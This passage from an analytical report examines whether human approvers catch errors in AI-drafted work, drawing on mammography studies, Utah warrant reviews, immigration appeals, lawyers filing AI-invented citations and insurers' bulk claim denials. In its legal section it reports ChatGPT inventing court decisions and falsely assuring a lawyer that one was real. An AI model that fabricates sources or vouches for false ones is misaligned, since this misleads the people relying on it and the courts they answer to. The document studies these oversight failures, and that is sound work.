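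A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action*, did include unaided reading. Taib, Partridge and colleagues asked ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial system. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results, which appeared in July 2026. For cancers the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI.

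Eye tracking showed that readers also looked slightly less at these images. They fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, and held it for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Changes of 4 to 6 percent seem too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Readers probably still saw many of the suspicious areas but assumed they were harmless because the AI hadn't flagged them. The circuit-board inspectors described earlier also kept searching but noticed less.

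The same readers correctly cleared 39 percent of the healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged when they used it, compared with 21 percent without it. Part of the results may therefore be because readers became generally more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would have led them to clear more healthy women and miss more cancers. Everyone used the AI in that round, so the design can't fully separate the AI's effect from such a change. The 14 cancers that the AI missed are also too few for a precise estimate.

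Other recent results are mixed. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in around a third of cases. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an eye-tracking study in which AI improved detection and helped radiologists give more attention to suspicious areas. But directing their attention can hurt when the cancer is somewhere other than where the AI points.

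### Checking an AI compared with checking a colleague

All these experiments compared radiologists with AI to radiologists without it, or right suggestions to wrong ones. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared how people check an AI's work with how they check a colleague's, which is closer to a supervisor's position. Five radiologists and an AI system separately marked suspicious areas on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four other radiologists then acted as second readers. Each received about half the cases from the AI and half from a human, with identical-looking boxes around the suspicious areas. In half of the cases, they were told who had drawn the boxes.

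Second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first reading when it came from the AI. This runs against the simplest form of the deference prediction, that people accept a machine's work more readily than a person's. Knowing the first reader's identity also raised the share of errors that second readers corrected, from 13.6 to 19.1 percent.

The extra corrections mostly removed false alarms, some of which were easy to recognise. Second readers corrected 63 percent of the AI's false alarms about large benign calcium deposits but only 21 percent of those about benign masses. They also dismissed 13 findings that the AI had got right, so they may partly have been more willing to disagree with the AI, whether or not it was wrong. Even with the extra corrections, final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8 percent, compared with 85.0 percent after a human),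 because the AI had raised many more false alarms. The study's listed affiliations include Hera-MI, which makes the AI system.

Across both kinds of first reader, second readers cancelled 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. A box on the screen shows a second reader which spot to judge, but nothing marks a cancer that the first reader missed. When they used AI, the British readers likewise became better at clearing healthy women it had wrongly flagged but worse at finding cancers it had missed. An approver has the same difficulty noticing facts that an AI leaves out of a letter.

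Dratsch's radiologists, in contrast, often accepted errors in plain view, possibly because they received a complete verdict instead of a mark to examine, and ten correct verdicts in a row had given them reason to trust the system. A finished termination letter is also a verdict, and an approver will usually have seen far more than ten good ones. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias. The mammogram experiment did not test this, and physicians in Liu and Wu's experiment did not become more accurate when told that they bore full responsibility.

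### Applying the hospital evidence to government approval

Hospitals can find out who was right, because a woman recalled after screening has further tests, and tissue samples settle whether she has cancer. If a radiologist wrongly clears her, a cancer registry may record the diagnosis later. A benefits agency has no equivalent, because someone who wrongly loses a payment may not appeal, and someone who wrongly keeps one has no reason to. Counting successful appeals would miss errors of both kinds. To find them, an agency would have to pay experts to reinvestigate a random sample of files, including files nobody had disputed.

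MASAI's division of labour depended on knowing which examinations were likely to show cancer. The makers of Transpara trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, including more than 10,000 marked cancers confirmed by biopsy. Earlier studies had also shown that most cancers detected at screening fell in the top risk group. An agency can't safely send low-risk drafts to one official until it has comparable evidence that drafts labelled "low-risk" contain few faults. If it trains a system on past approvals, the system may learn only which drafts officials used to sign.

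Radiologists also get feedback that approvers seldom get. In MASAI's first analysis, which covered 80,000 women, 28 percent of the women recalled in the AI group turned out to have cancer, so a radiologist who follows up recalls can learn fairly soon whether they recall too many. Missed cancers take longer to discover, so MASAI needed a two-year follow-up.

Hospital staff also have more evidence to check than an approver who receives only a letter. The radiologist sees the whole mammogram, and the nurse holds the medicine and can read the patient's chart. The letter is closer to the AI's report on the mammogram than to the mammogram itself. Radiologists with the full image still missed cancers when the AI did not flag them, so there is little reason to expect an approver with less evidence to do better.

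The consequences of refusing also differ. A radiologist with doubts can recall the woman for more tests, which the screening programme expects for about 2 percent of women. The recall may frighten her, but it commits nobody to treatment. An approver who can only sign or reject has no such middle course, though the agency could create one by letting them order further inquiries while the payment continues.

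Some practices carry over more easily. MASAI's researchers monitored the overall recall rate throughout the trial, because a fall might have meant that radiologists were missing cancers, and they decided that they could halt the trial if the detection rate fell to 3 per 1,000. They still warned that radiologists might come to rely too much on AI as they gained confidence in it. When researchers installed Google's system at 12 British sites, the mammograms there differed enough from the earlier ones that the system needed a new threshold for raising an alarm. An agency would face the same problem whenever benefit rules or the mix of claimants changed, even if its approver worked as carefully as before.

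## Reading the evidence from judges and jurors

Some court arrangements resemble parts of an agency's approval process, though these cases don't involve AI. A judge reviewing a search warrant application works alone on papers that a police officer prepared, so warrant reviews offer evidence about how one person handles a finished application. Jurors who hear that a higher court will review their decision offer evidence about sharing responsibility with later reviewers. The US Board of Immigration Appeals moved most of its cases from three-member panels to single members, which is closer to removing colleagues from a chain.

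### A judge alone with an application

Police in the United States generally need a warrant to search a home. To issue one, a judge must find *probable cause*, a fairly low standard that requires reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime and that the search will find evidence of it.

In Utah, an officer applies for a warrant by filling in an online template with the facts, the officer's qualifications and the things to be searched. A prosecutor sometimes reviews the application. The system then alerts an on-call judge, who decides without hearing from the suspect. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* (2018), the judge clicks a green thumbs-up to approve or a red thumbs-down to refuse. Judges give a reason when they refuse, but they can approve by issuing a warrant that mostly reuses the officer's text.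 This is much like a sole approver's job, except that a human rather than an AI writes the application.

de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 applications that nearly 120 Utah judges received between March 2017 and January 2020. Leaving out applications that officers withdrew, judges approved over 93 percent at first submission and 98 percent eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one warrant in ten within a minute.

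Utah's judiciary disputed the findings in April 2026. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said the researchers had left inaccuracies in their data uncorrected and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

Reviews can average 12 minutes with a median of three, as when nine take three minutes each and the tenth takes 93. The researchers' average was about nine minutes after they removed 17 reviews that had apparently lasted more than 60 hours, and nearly 23 minutes with those included. A judge who leaves an application open on the screen overnight can raise the average a great deal without reading more closely, so the median better describes an ordinary review.

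The complaint about inaccurate data is harder to assess, because the quoted statement doesn't identify the errors. Some judges had told the researchers that the software logged them out partway through a review. If the clock restarted when they returned, the recorded times would be too short. De Figueiredo and colleagues found no evidence of this but acknowledge that their data probably wouldn't reveal it.

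### Why approval rates mislead

An approval rate of 98 percent doesn't prove that a judge is rubber-stamping applications. If 200 of 10,000 applications are defective, a judge who makes no mistakes will approve the other 9,800, which is 98 percent.

| How the judge decides | Defective applications refused | Sound applications refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every defect | 200 | 0 | 98% |
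| Catches half the defects | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Never checks | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 2 percent at random | About 4 | About 196 | 98% |

The perfect judge and the one who refuses at random have the same approval rate. To tell them apart, someone has to know which applications were defective. If *d* is the share of applications that are defective, *h* the share of defects the judge catches and *f* the share of sound applications the judge refuses, then

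refusal rate = *dh* + (1 − *d*)*f*.

Utah judges refused roughly 6.5 percent of first submissions. Assuming they never refused a sound application, they caught every defective one if 6.5 percent were defective, half if 13 percent were, and a quarter if 26 percent were. The researchers could not tell how many defective applications the judges missed, because they could not obtain the text of refused applications, and judging whether each of the nearly 30,000 approved ones met the legal standard would have taken too long.

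The final approval rate also doesn't show corrections. Of every 100 applications, including those later withdrawn, judges approved about 90 on first submission and another seven after officers resubmitted them. An officer may have added missing evidence before resubmitting, so a refusal could have improved a warrant that the final figures count simply as approved. Officers who expect a careful review may also prepare better applications from the start, so a strict judge could have a high approval rate.

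Officers can also choose their judge to some extent. Several told the researchers they had waited to apply until a more favourable judge came on duty. A lenient judge may therefore receive some of the weakest applications.

Approval rates are more informative when judges handle similar work. Some Utah judges approved almost every application, while others in the same district approved fewer than 80 percent. Most refused at least 4 or 5 percent, and de Figueiredo and colleagues take this as a sign that judges who refused none may have treated review as a formality. Máximo Langer, who reviewed the study for the legal scholarship site Jotwell, finds the argument persuasive. Officers' preference for lenient judges would strengthen it, because those judges should have had more applications to refuse. But the differences in approval rates don't show which judges were right, because a judge who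 refuses 20 percent may be rejecting sound applications.

### Whether the judges had time to read

Review times can show what approval rates cannot, that a judge had too little time to check an application properly. Utah's system recorded when a judge opened the application and when the judge decided. The judge could not have spent longer than that reading, and probably spent less, since the time also includes clicking through the form and making any changes to the warrant.

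The median approved application had 979 words. An average adult would need just over four minutes to read that much nonfiction, but the median approval took 2 minutes and 50 seconds. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the applications they approved.

However, judges see the same template again and again, and may reasonably skip the standard wording and the officer's account of their own experience. The researchers used a language model to extract the facts of each case, which had a median length of 465 words. Reading those at an ordinary speed takes about two minutes, leaving nearly a minute to think and click. The model tended to leave out some relevant text, so the true margin is probably smaller, but a three-minute median is still fairly weak evidence of neglect.

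The fastest approvals are much harder to defend. De Figueiredo and colleagues examined 1,863 warrants that judges approved within a minute, leaving out resubmissions and drink-driving cases. The median application contained 438 words of facts, and the median review took 43 seconds. At that pace, a judge would have had to read more than 600 words a minute to get through the facts alone. Hashimoto, the linguist on the team, says in Proof Over Precedent's *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (2026) that people skim at around 450 words a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking. The application had nearly 2,700 words, mostly facts, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it.

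Judges have offered several explanations for approving warrants quickly. Judge Todd Shaughnessy told The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) that officers sometimes call to discuss a case before applying. He also said that one crime scene can produce as many as 70 applications that differ by only a sentence or two, and that he skips to the new part. About a third of the nearly 300 warrants that judges approved within 30 seconds in one year were for testing a suspected drunk driver's blood, and those requests are short and similar.

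The researchers tested most of these explanations. Removing drink-driving cases raised the median approval time from 2:50 to 3:11, and counting only first submissions raised it to 2:53. Removing applications that closely resembled others lowered it slightly. About half of the one-minute approvals had a near copy elsewhere in the data, but so did about half of all approvals, so repetition may explain particular fast decisions without explaining the general pattern. The timestamps don't record telephone calls, though judges told the researchers they seldom spoke to officers before deciding.

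Longer applications also received little extra time. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. De Figueiredo said in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that this suggests perfunctory reading. But the data still included approvals that had apparently taken up to 43 hours, and a few applications left open for that long can hide a relationship among ordinary reviews. When the researchers controlled for the judge's background, the district, the time and the type of warrant, each additional 600 words was associated with about one more minute of review. Judges apparently spent more time on longer applications, but not enough to read the extra words carefully.

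Refusals took a median of 6 minutes and 54 seconds, more than twice as long as approvals. A judge who checks for each legal requirement can stop at the first one that is missing, which might make refusals quicker. De Figueiredo and colleagues think that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. But refusing also means giving a reason, and a muddled application may take longer to understand. An agency with similar records for its approvers would need to separate time spent finding a fault from time spent explaining it.

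A short review also doesn't always indicate a deferential judge. Judges who had worked as criminal defence lawyers approved warrants more than two minutes faster, on average, after the researchers adjusted for other differences, and may have known where to look. Electronic approval doesn't seem to be the main reason reviews are short. The researchers cite a 1985 study by Richard Van Duizend and colleagues, who watched 84 warrant proceedings long before electronic warrants became common and recorded a median length of 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

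Michael Drechsel, a Utah court administrator, told The Salt Lake Tribune that critics should ask whether judges approve warrants without probable cause, not how long they take. To look for such mistakes, de Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and another 40 from the one-minute group. In one case, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA from two suspects without explaining what the DNA would help to prove. In another, a judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone". The warrant did not name the phone's owner, so read literally, it allowed police to seize any rose gold iPhone.

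These examples show that judges approved some defective warrants. But the researchers do not give the share of warrants that were defective, or compare the errors in fast and slow reviews. Without those figures, nobody can say how many more defects Utah judges would catch if they spent ten minutes on each application. An agency could test this more directly by planting errors in the work its approvers review.

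### Expecting someone else to catch the mistake

A Utah judge is the only person who must agree before the search, but if it leads to a prosecution, the defence can challenge the warrant and ask the trial judge to exclude the evidence. The prospect of later review could make the first judge feel less responsible. A 1979 report on Virginia's courts quoted the view that magistrates should generally approve warrants because the police know the facts best and the trial judge will decide the case on its merits.

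Later review catches few mistakes. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, in which defendants challenged physical evidence in fewer than 5 percent of cases and succeeded in 0.69 percent. Judge James Blanch told The Salt Lake Tribune that he had seen two challenges to warrants in six years. Steve Burton, a defence lawyer, pointed out that when police search a home and find nothing, there is usually no prosecution in which to challenge the warrant. The people with the best grounds for complaint may therefore never get to court.

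The approving judge also learns little from later challenges. De Figueiredo and colleagues explained to Proof Over Precedent that a different judge usually handles the prosecution, and nobody routinely tells the first judge what happened to the warrant. In Utah, a judge can approve warrants alone for years without learning which approvals were mistakes. The study did not measure how responsible judges felt, so it can't show whether they relied on the trial court or trusted the police.

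The Supreme Court addressed the danger of jurors relying on later review in *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985). A jury had convicted Bobby Caldwell of murdering a shopkeeper during a robbery and had to decide whether to sentence him to death. His lawyers stressed the weight of that decision. The prosecutor replied that it was not final because a higher court would review it, and the trial judge told the jurors that this was proper for them to hear. The Supreme Court overturned the death sentence, holding that a state cannot rely on a death sentence from jurors who have been led to believe that someone else is responsible for deciding whether the defendant should die.

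The Court reasoned that an appeals court looks for legal errors and generally presumes that the jury chose the right sentence, so if jurors leave the choice to that court, perhaps nobody will make it properly. The Court also worried that jurors who were unsure might vote for death to express their disapproval of the crime, trusting a higher court to correct them if they went too far. Jurors who thought only a death sentence would be reviewed would have another reason to choose it, because a life sentence would be final.

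An agency could create the same incentive by accident, since recipients appeal only when they lose a benefit. An approver who is unsure about a termination may sign it because the recipient can challenge it, although many recipients won't. An agency can reasonably tell approvers that an appeal exists, but it shouldn't suggest that the appeal will repeat their check. The Court made a similar distinction in *Romano v. Oklahoma* (1994), when it limited *Caldwell* to statements that mislead jurors about their role and make them feel less responsible than they should.

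In *Caldwell*, the Court made a legal judgment about what could distort a sentence, but it did not measure how the prosecutor's remark affected the jury. The Capital Jury Project provides some evidence about how jurors see their responsibility, from interviews with about 1,200 former jurors in 14 states. When asked who or what was most responsible for the defendant's punishment, about half named the defendant, about a third named the law, and only about 15 percent named the jury or the individual juror.

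These answers suggest that people with the power to decide don't always see themselves as chiefly responsible for the result. But a juror who named the defendant may have meant that the crime deserved the punishment, and still felt heavily responsible for the vote. In some of the states, a judge could also override the jury's choice. The jurors answered after the trial, so any link between their answers and their votes would be hard to interpret. Someone who had voted for death might later place the responsibility elsewhere to make the decision easier to live with.

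### From three board members to one

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Justice Department, reviews the decisions of immigration judges. Three-member panels once decided most appeals. A 1999 rule let single members approve some decisions without a written opinion, and a 2002 rule made single-member review the norm, keeping panels for six kinds of case. People still prepared the decisions and the case papers, so the change resembles a move from a human chain to a lone official.

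The share of appeals decided in the immigrant's favour then fell from about one in four to one in ten, according to a 2003 study by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney for the American Bar Association. If deciding alone had made members check more carefully, we might expect them to have found more errors in the immigration judges' decisions. But several other changes could also explain the fall.

The Board of Immigration Appeals was trying to clear a backlog of more than 50,000 cases. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), a federal appeals court noted that the member who rejected Albathani's appeal had apparently decided over 50 cases that day, about one every ten minutes over nine hours. The court still upheld the single-member procedure. Three members with ten minutes for each case might also have missed a lot.

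The rules made rejecting an appeal easier than allowing it. A single member could uphold an immigration judge's decision with a standard order of a few lines, but usually had to refer the case to a panel to reverse it. This difference also makes a simple comparison between panels and single members after 2002 misleading. Panels would rule for immigrants more often even if they checked decisions no better, because they received the cases that a member already wanted to reverse.

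The 2002 rule also required members to accept an immigration judge's findings of fact unless they were clearly wrong, so some appeals that would once have succeeded now failed. The attorney general cut the board to 11 members, and several of those who left had ruled for immigrants relatively often. Their departure would have lowered the success rate even if the remaining members had decided cases as before.

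All of these changes probably reduced the number of successful appeals, and they happened too close together for us to tell from the overall figures how much each one mattered. A fair test would have randomly assigned similar appeals to one member or three, with the same time for each member, the same legal standard and the same freedom to reverse. Even if fewer appeals succeeded before single members under those conditions, that would not show that single members were less accurate, since the panels might have been too generous.

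Reversals by outside courts give some indication of the quality of the board's decisions. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), a federal appeals court reported that over a year it had reversed the board, wholly or partly, in 40 percent of the 136 board cases it decided on the merits, compared with 18 percent of the 82 other civil cases in which the government was defending a ruling in its favor. That suggests serious problems at the board, although immigrants and their lawyers had chosen which decisions to challenge. The court gave no figure from before 2002, so its comparison can't establish that single-member review caused the problems.

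The Justice Department has changed the board's size and procedures several times since then, including a cut from 28 members to 15 in 2025, so later results are also hard to attribute to members deciding alone. An agency that replaces a panel with a sole approver can at least avoid one feature of the 2002 rule by letting that person refuse a draft without first persuading two colleagues.

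## Reading the evidence from people who sign machine-prepared documents

Police officers wrote the applications that Utah's judges approved. Lawyers, judges, insurance physicians and caseworkers now sign documents that software helped to prepare, so their position is closer than that of Utah's judges to an official approving AI work.

### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for its contents, and a judge can fine the lawyer for citing invented cases. Looking up a citation in a legal database takes only a minute or two. If personal responsibility were enough to make people check, invented citations would rarely reach a court.

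Courts find material made up by AI every day. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. The list had 149 cases on 9 June 2025 and 690 on 16 December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the AI vendor Vaquill (2026). It grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day since.

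These counts can't show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings they prepare with AI. Charlotin says that his list does not track all use of AI in court filings. Two invented scenarios lead to the same count:

| | Signers who usually check | Signers who never check |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 1,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Drafts with an invented citation | 20,000 | 4,000 |
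| Faulty drafts that the signer files anyway | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Faulty filings that a court notices | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Signers catch four in five faulty drafts in the first scenario and none in the second. The list also includes people who represent themselves, and omits fabrications that neither the opponent nor the judge noticed.

Growth in the count is just as ambiguous. More lawyers may be using AI, opposing lawyers may have learned to look up every citation, or signers may have become more careless. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But lawyers and judges have little reason to check old filings.

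*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. The authors had put their names to these papers, and peer reviewers had passed them. Some reviewers may not have read the papers, since AI wrote an estimated 21 percent of the reviews submitted to another conference, ICLR 2026. The one-in-twenty figure covers all accepted papers, including any written without AI, so the rate among AI-assisted papers is probably higher. Lawyers may let fewer invented references through, because they face fines.

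*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one of the first of these court cases, shows how a signer's check can fail. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Schwartz could not practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, which cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. LoDuca trusted Schwartz and did not look up the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they stood by the decisions after the airline's lawyers questioned whether they were real.

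Only LoDuca signed the filing, but he had deferred to a colleague, who had deferred to a machine. Cases like this don't cleanly test what happens when one person bears all the responsibility, because the signer may be relying on a colleague whom the court never sees.

An invented case is also one of the easier AI errors to find, because anyone who looks up the citation will see that the case doesn't exist. If a tool cites a real case that doesn't support the argument, the signer has to read the case to find out. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools built to retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time.

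### Orders that skipped the reviewers

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders their staff had prepared with AI. The orders misquoted state law, referred to people who weren't in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Both judges had a chain of reviewers who were supposed to catch such errors.

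In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Judge Wingate (2025) explained in a letter that drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, but the court had published an early draft by mistake. Judge Neals (2025) gave a similar explanation for an order in New Jersey, where an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone and against the judge's policy.

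On this account, the reviewers never saw the drafts, so the cases provide no evidence about how many errors a chain catches when drafts go through it. Both judges also had a reason to favor this explanation, since publishing the wrong draft is less embarrassing than having several people approve invented quotations. Neither letter makes clear whether the judge had read the draft before the court published it.

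A chain protects people fully only if every draft goes through it. If reviewers catch 78 percent of the errors in the drafts they see, but one draft in ten skips them, the chain catches only about 70 percent of all errors. An agency with a sole approver can prevent skipped reviews fairly simply by having its software hold each letter until that person signs. An agency with a chain could do the same, but its software would have to record each reviewer's agreement.

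Opposing lawyers pointed out the errors in both cases. In Mississippi, the court replaced the order within three days. In New Jersey, defence counsel wrote to the judge about the mistakes 22 days after the court published the opinion. A person who receives a termination letter sent in error seldom has a lawyer who could catch the mistake.

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he receives it. Staff must also print each cited case and attach it to the final draft. The printouts may help as much as the extra clerk, because they let the judge compare the draft with its sources without searching for them. Neals has put his ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened his review procedure. A written ban could still fail in the same way if an intern hides the use of AI.

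Senator Chuck Grassley, who asked both judges for explanations, argued that blaming a clerk or an intern doesn't excuse a judge. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he quotes an appeals court's warning that using AI "does not excuse carelessness or failure to follow professional standards". Judges are therefore responsible for the orders they sign, but these two had been responsible all along, and that had not ensured that anyone checked the orders.

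### Physicians who denied claims in bulk

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, found that the health insurer Cigna had software that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Company documents showed that doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes each, the median time for a Utah warrant, the denials would have taken 15,000 hours.

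One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Even with 160 working hours spent on nothing else, that leaves less than ten seconds per claim. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor who said denying 50 claims took about ten seconds: "We literally click and submit."

Two members of Cigna health plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California. They allege that it broke state insurance rules by failing to review claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding.

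That reply may be a reasonable defence of the software. If a claim's codes plainly fall outside what the policy covers, a fixed rule can correctly reject it instantly. But in that case the doctor's approval adds nothing, and a patient whose circumstances justify an exception has to appeal. According to PBS, US health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2 percent of them.

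The Cigna doctors aren't good evidence of automation bias, because they may not have trusted the software more than their own judgment. Cigna's process didn't require them to read anything. Telling them they bore full responsibility would not have given them the patient's file or the time to read it.

### Caseworkers who must explain only their disagreement

The UK Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend actions to immigration staff. The campaign group Privacy International complained about it to the UK's data protection regulator in August 2025. According to PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms*, one objection is that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Computer Weekly reports that the complaint describes this kind of feature as a "design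 nudge" towards accepting recommendations with little scrutiny.

The Home Office describes a more modest tool. Responding to an investigation by the regulator, the ICO, the Home Office said IPIC applies rules to immigration records and recommends actions for staff to consider next. It said the wider programme saves staff from searching for the next record and leaves them more time for casework.

How much the asymmetry matters depends on what happens after an official accepts. A mistaken acceptance wastes some time if it only opens a file that a caseworker then investigates, but if accepting leads more or less directly to enforcement, the official's click is the main safeguard. Privacy International alleges that the tool has legal or similarly significant effects on people without meaningful human review. The Home Office's description neither confirms nor rules this out.

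Requiring reasons only for disagreement means that acting on a mild doubt takes extra work, as it did in the carbon-emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, where people had to supply corrections. The agency also gets written reasons only for the recommendations that officials questioned, so an auditor can't tell whether anybody thought about the ones they accepted. Asking for a reason either way would remove the asymmetry but slow down every case.

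### How often officials follow a machine

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an experiment in which American judges saw recommendations from the PSA, a tool that scores the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The judges followed the recommendations 70 percent of the time. Several other studies in the review also found that people frequently overrode algorithmic advice.

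A 70 percent agreement rate can overstate the tool's influence, because the judges might have made many of the same decisions without it. If they would have made the recommended choice in 65 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation, the tool raised agreement by only 5 percentage points. In a laboratory study that the review cites, participants changed their predictions in just 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

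Disagreeing with a machine doesn't always show good judgment either. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), whose work the review summarises, found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from algorithmic advice on sentencing. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences, which may reflect the judges' bias. Another study in the review found that some judges did better than the algorithm.

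The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer to machines more than to other people. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert. In a second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again with no significant difference between human and algorithmic predictions.

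Those participants were not officials. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, they again found no special deference to the algorithm, but this time they found no selective use of its advice. They ran the repeat shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

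These experiments compare machine advice with human advice, so they are most relevant to a supervisor who used to receive a caseworker's recommendation and now receives an AI's. They don't show that officials scrutinise either kind of advice enough, because an official who accepted every recommendation from both sources would show no special deference to the machine.

*Just Like I Thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, reports another kind of selective use among Dutch police officers, who were shown a mock system that recommended where to patrol. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and adding an explanation did not increase their trust. Selten and colleagues point out that this could help officers resist faulty advice, but it also limits how far a fair system can correct a biased officer. The officers could compare each recommendation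 with their own view, but an approver who has read only the AI's draft may not have one.

In Snow's interviews for *From satisficing to artificing*, frontline officials also rarely reported deferring outright to algorithmic tools. They most often combined the tool with their own judgment, and next most often ignored it. But people can't report errors they failed to notice, and few professionals would readily describe themselves as deferring to a computer.

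Short experiments may also underestimate deference that develops with use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on tools that give people direct answers. People relied on these tools more over time and then missed even obvious errors. A finished draft letter is a similar kind of help, and an approver may receive such drafts every working day for years.

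The deference prediction therefore needs qualifying. Officials are more likely to accept a machine's advice when it fits what they already believe, when questioning it takes extra work, or when they have no independent view of the case. They don't appear to accept it just because a machine produced it.

### What careful review costs the reviewer

Social workers who use AI to write up their conversations are in a position much like a sole approver's. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes a finding from this research that social workers assume full responsibility for the tools, but their views of the tools' accuracy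 and of the "human in the loop" vary significantly. People can evidently agree that they are responsible without agreeing on what they have to check. The interviews don't show how many errors each person caught.

Some reviewers respond to responsibility by checking everything. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work, but still verified them completely because they could not delegate their clinical responsibility. They reported no significant time savings. This fits the undiluted-responsibility prediction, although three physicians are a very small sample. The drafts also contained almost no errors, so the study can't show how reliably the physicians would catch them.

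Software engineers describe a similar burden. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began adopting AI. Employees reported a heavier workload and anxiety about being accountable for what the AI produced. To answer for code they had not written, they had to figure out how it worked. Pressure to adopt AI and unclear rules made the strain worse, so working with AI was not its only cause. Earlier research by Alami and other co-authors found that using AI to review code shifted responsibility from the team to the individual. This supports the first step of the undiluted-responsibility prediction, but anxious engineers are not necessarily better at finding faults.

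People using AI can also produce documents faster than reviewers can check them. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, report that someone can now generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, while an expert needs hours to check and rewrite it. The drafter used to do about 80 percent of the work and the reviewer 20 percent, and AI has roughly reversed those shares. If checking takes three hours, one person producing a report every half hour would keep six full-time reviewers busy.

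Tate and Yang say that reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". They also warn that when experienced reviewers burn out and leave, their replacements may be junior staff who trust AI more and sign more quickly. This evidence comes mainly from an industry panel, not a systematic survey, but the review workload is a problem for any agency that expects to save money by automating only the drafting.

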